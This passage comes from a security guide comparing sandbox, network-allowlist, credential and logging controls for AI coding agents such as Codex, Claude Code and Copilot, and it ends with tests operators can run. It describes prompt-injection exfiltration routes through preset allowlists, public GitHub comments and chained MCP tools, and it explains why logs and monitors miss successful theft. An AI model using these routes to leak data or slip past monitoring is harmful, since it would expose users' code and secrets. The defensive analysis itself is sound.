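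A company can set the default with a template, a saved configuration that new sessions reuse. A session's own settings can't broaden the template's network policy. Restricted mode accepts up to 100 exact host names and no wildcards, and every subdomain or redirect destination needs its own entry. Listing them all is tedious, but it prevents a developer from using a single wildcard to approve thousands of storage folders owned by strangers.

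An MCP server that runs in the hosted sandbox and exchanges text directly with the agent's program currently needs open network access, so a team that uses one can't restrict that sandbox's network access.

### A key that the agent can read

Developers can also connect their own sandboxes to the Agents API. A program called the executor, which runs in the sandbox, then needs an OpenAI key, and OpenAI warns that code written by the agent can read that key. The key can be used only to connect environments, not to start a session, call a model or open a vault.

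The service that controls a sandbox must be able to identify it. When OpenAI runs the sandbox, it can handle the connection itself. OpenAI doesn't control the network around a developer's own machines, so a key is the simplest proof that a sandbox there belongs to the customer. If the key has to be readable, the best protection is to make it nearly useless for any other purpose. In terms of the three conditions, the set *P* for this key contains a single operation.

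The key is still a risk if stolen, because it is a bearer token and works for anyone who has it. OpenAI doesn't describe what a thief could do by connecting their own machine, but in the worst case, an application might send that machine work and the files it needs. OpenAI recommends a dedicated project for each application, which should limit the damage, and tells developers to revoke keys when necessary. The application's main key is far more dangerous because it can run sessions and may also be able to change vaults, so it belongs outside the sandbox.

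Claude Code on the web also leaves a limited credential in the sandbox, which the agent uses for Git. Anthropic's proxy controls what the agent can do with it. Anthropic previously described a check that restricted pushes to one configured branch, but by November 2026 its documentation stated that the proxy does not limit which branches a push can update. The proxy does reject branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch. A developer who wants to protect the main version of the code now has to set branch protection rules on GitHub.

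The same proxy serves GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session, which blocks attempts to copy the code into an attacker's repository through that API. It also rejects all GraphQL requests, so the usual command for opening a pull request, `gh pr`, fails and the agent has to use GitHub's REST API instead.

### When adding a secret also opens a host

OpenAI's Agents API keeps network reach and credentials separate. Each sandbox has a list of hosts it may contact, and each vault secret has its own list of hosts that may receive it. With restricted access, a request that needs a secret works only if its host is on both lists.

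On a user's own machine, Claude Code offers a similar pair of lists for credentials that the user chooses to "mask", or replace with placeholders. If the user omits the second list, the proxy will send the real value to any host on the first, much as Managed Agents does with an "unrestricted" secret.

Claude Code on the web links the two controls. When someone adds a secret for a host, sessions can contact that host even if the environment's network level would forbid it. This is convenient, since the secret would be useless without a connection. But adding an API key also widens the sandbox's network reach, and a colleague who checks only the allowlist won't notice. GitHub traffic and connectors also bypass the allowlist, so an environment whose network level is "None" can still exchange data with outside services.

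Masking in the local version also works with Amazon's signed requests, which simpler brokers can't handle. Claude Code's proxy calculates a new signature with the real keys, although it can't do this for streaming uploads or signed links. Masking depends on TLS interception, which is still an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code blocks all access to a masked credential file, so any tool that needs the file stops working in the sandbox.

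### Preset allowlists

A new environment in Claude Code on the web starts with a preset allowlist of more than 100 entries. The bug fix needs only one of them, a package registry. The list includes `*.amazonaws.com`, `*.googleapis.com` and `*.r2.cloudflarestorage.com`, which cover storage belonging to any customer of Amazon, Google or Cloudflare. It also includes addresses at Datadog and Honeycomb, two monitoring companies whose services receive data from other people's software. A stranger with an account at any of these companies could receive stolen files there. Anthropic says its proxy protects against malicious requests but doesn't explain how the proxy detects them.

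PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) rates unrestricted internet access in a Codex cloud environment a "critical" risk and the "Common dependencies" preset a "high" one. Starting from an empty list and adding domains is still a "medium" risk, because many useful services accept uploads to an attacker's account. PromptArmor's example of a bad preset entry is azure.com, which Johann Rehberger had used to leak data from Codex. According to PromptArmor, the attack still worked in May 2026.

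PromptArmor points out another weakness of presets. They are public and many customers use them, so an attacker can write one injection for a host on the list and expect it to work in many companies. If a company writes its own list, the attacker at least has to guess which hosts are on it.

The main argument for presets is that packages won't install without them, and it is stronger for Claude Code on the web than for Codex. Anthropic applies one network level to both the setup script and the agent, so turning the network off also stops the setup script from downloading packages. Codex separates the setup and agent phases, so most agents there should need no preset.

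OpenAI's own staff use a much shorter list. OpenAI (2026) published example settings from its internal use of Codex that automatically allow only a Microsoft login address and `*.openai.com`. The settings block pastebin.com, a site for publishing text, and require approval for unfamiliar domains. Even this list may leave a gap, because `*.openai.com` includes an API where anyone can open an account. OpenAI requires employees to sign in to Codex through the company's workspace, but the published settings don't show whether anything checks the keys in other requests.

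GitHub lets administrators write more precise entries. An entry can be a domain, which also covers its subdomains, or a web address that limits the agent to one path on one host. A company could turn off GitHub's preset and allow only its own project's folder on an internal registry.

GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that organisations could set these rules for all their repositories at once. By default, though, repository administrators still decide whether to use the firewall and the preset. They can also add entries to the organisation's list but can't delete any, so the combined list can be longer than either group intended.

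Amazon's Kiro offers a similar choice for its web agent. Kiro's *Internet Access* describes three levels: connections only, common dependencies and the open internet. Even the narrowest level lets the agent copy repositories from GitHub and GitLab and open pull requests. The agent can do most of the bug fix with that access, but it could also leak code if one of those repositories is public.

### Tool servers outside the sandbox

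The table describes the limits on code in the sandbox, but many agents also use MCP servers that run elsewhere. On a user's machine, Claude Code starts local MCP servers outside its sandbox, with the user's full access. The list of allowed domains doesn't limit them, and they can read the real value of a masked credential.

GitHub's firewall has the same gap. It covers only programs that the agent starts through its command-line tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. GitHub configures some MCP servers by default, so the gap affects even people who never added one.

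Cowork originally ran local servers inside its virtual machine. Anthropic moved them out because they were harder to audit there and tended to break when the virtual machine changed. Some also had to communicate with programs on the user's computer, such as databases, so they had to run outside. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user installs, and administrators decide which ones to allow.

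Suppose the developer fixing the export function has connected two such tools, one that queries the company database and one that posts messages to a chat service. The sandbox has no network access and contains no credentials. An injected instruction could still make the agent fetch customer records with the first tool and post them with the second, sending the data outside the company without any connection from the sandbox.

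But a tool server outside the sandbox can also be a good place for a credential. Anthropic recommends this arrangement for some services because the agent sees only the tool's functions and never the credential. It also avoids TLS interception. The risk depends on what the tool can do. A tool that can only read the `reports` table is safer than giving the agent a database login, but a tool that runs any database command is almost equivalent to the login.

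Some platforms let developers limit which tools an agent can use. In OpenAI's example of a GitHub connection, the agent may use only two functions, one that searches bug reports and one that reads them. Developers also need to know where each connection starts, because the sandbox's network policy may not cover it. In the Agents API, the policy applies to MCP connections made from the sandbox but not to those made from OpenAI's own service.

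Remote tools carry an extra risk, because their owner can change what they do after the user approves them. A local tool is easier to check, since the user can read its code and keep the same version.

Users of Claude Code can restrict local servers by running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime. Anthropic says these options also cover file tools and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. Servers that depend on other programs on the computer may then stop working, which is why Anthropic moved them out of Cowork's virtual machine.

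### What operators can log

Network decisions are easy to record. Codex can export a log entry each time its proxy allows or denies a connection. It can also export user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and MCP server use. OpenShell sends its security logs to a central gateway. When GitHub's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, showing the developer the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it.

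These records reveal failed attacks better than successful ones. A blocked connection to an unknown server stands out, but a successful theft usually goes through an approved host and is logged as an allowed connection. If the proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, the record contains little more than the host and the time.

Decrypting traffic is only of limited help in detecting misuse. Suppose a hijacked agent posts private source code in a comment on a public GitHub page. The log shows a valid POST request to GitHub with the developer's token, just as it does for a pull request the developer wanted. An operator who stored the full contents could see the code in the comment, but only if someone looked for it and knew it didn't belong there.

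OpenAI makes a similar point about ordinary security logs, which record that a program started or a file changed but not why, so it compares them with the agent's own logs. When security software on an employee's computer raises an alert about Codex, an AI system reads the user's original request, the tool calls and any network decisions, then gives its analysis to the security team.

Having an AI system compare the agent's logged actions with the user's request should expose many injections, such as when the user asked for a bug fix and the agent did something else. It would do less against an attack like Anthropic's February exercise, because the log would show that the user requested the action. The AI system could also become a target, because it has to read text that an attacker may have written. Detailed logs of prompts and tool results may contain the secrets the company wants to protect.

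Strong isolation can make monitoring harder. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs and files on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Cowork's virtual machine registers as a single program, and the software can't monitor what happens inside it. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The local version of Codex has weaker isolation, but endpoint software can monitor its commands because they run as ordinary programs on the computer.

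Companies can also have trouble getting complete logs from local agents. In early May 2026, PromptArmor quoted OpenAI saying that its Compliance API did not cover local use of Codex. Five days later, OpenAI wrote that signing in through ChatGPT made Codex activity available in its compliance logs. The two statements may refer to different services, or OpenAI may have changed what the logs cover.

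PromptArmor also found that users could change the settings that turn on log exports during a session. A separate file contains rules that users can't override, but Codex continues without them if it can't find a valid copy of the file. Operators should therefore treat missing logs as a warning sign.

### Testing each control separately

An agent that starts normally may still be running without its intended limits. Anthropic warns that its sandbox runtime starts even if the settings file doesn't exist. In that case the runtime blocks all network access, which is safe but confusing. Claude Code's mask for credential files has a more dangerous default. If the user's search pattern doesn't match the secret in the file, Claude Code may skip the mask and let commands read the original.

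Operators can find such mistakes with harmless tests. The agent has to run the tests itself, because commands that a user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. If Claude offers to retry a failed test without the sandbox, the user should decline, because the retry wouldn't test the sandbox's restrictions.

These tests check reach:

| Test from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
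|---|---|
| Connect to an approved host | Succeeds |
| Connect to the operator's own server, which is not on the list | Fails, and the server records nothing |
| Repeat with a program that ignores proxy settings | Fails |
| Look up a unique name in a domain the operator owns | The domain's name server receives no query |
| Contact the cloud metadata address | Fails |

The first test matters because a broken network connection would make all the others appear to pass. The operator should repeat the second test through the agent's web-fetching tool and each MCP server, since the sandbox's filter may not cover them.

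For credentials, the operator can create a dummy secret, a unique string that gives access to nothing valuable, and store it where a real secret would go. A dummy is safer than a real secret because anything the agent finds also goes to the company that runs the model.

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Search environment variables, files and logs for the dummy secret | The agent finds at most a placeholder |
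| Send the placeholder to a test server on the secret's host list | The server receives the dummy secret |
| Send the placeholder to another approved server | The server does not receive the dummy secret |
| Contact an approved service with a key from a second account | The proxy rejects or replaces the key |
| Revoke a test key while a session is using it | The next request fails |

The search should include the files that Anthropic lists as common places for credentials, such as `.env`, `.npmrc` and the settings folders of cloud tools. A real credential in one of them is a problem even if the dummy secret never appears. The test with a second account checks for the weakness that let files leak from Cowork. Trying to reach an unlisted host or searching for secrets would not reveal that weakness.

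For the last test, the operator should revoke the key at the service that issued it. Deleting a credential from OpenAI's vault does not revoke the original or stop running sessions, and replacing it leaves those sessions with the old value. In Claude Code on the web, archiving an environment leaves its secrets attached to running sessions.

Updates can change the results of these tests. Before version 2.1.284, for example, Claude Code's proxy would connect to whatever address an approved name resolved to. It now refuses names that resolve only to local addresses, including the cloud metadata service's address. An operator who tested an older version would need to run the tests again after updating.
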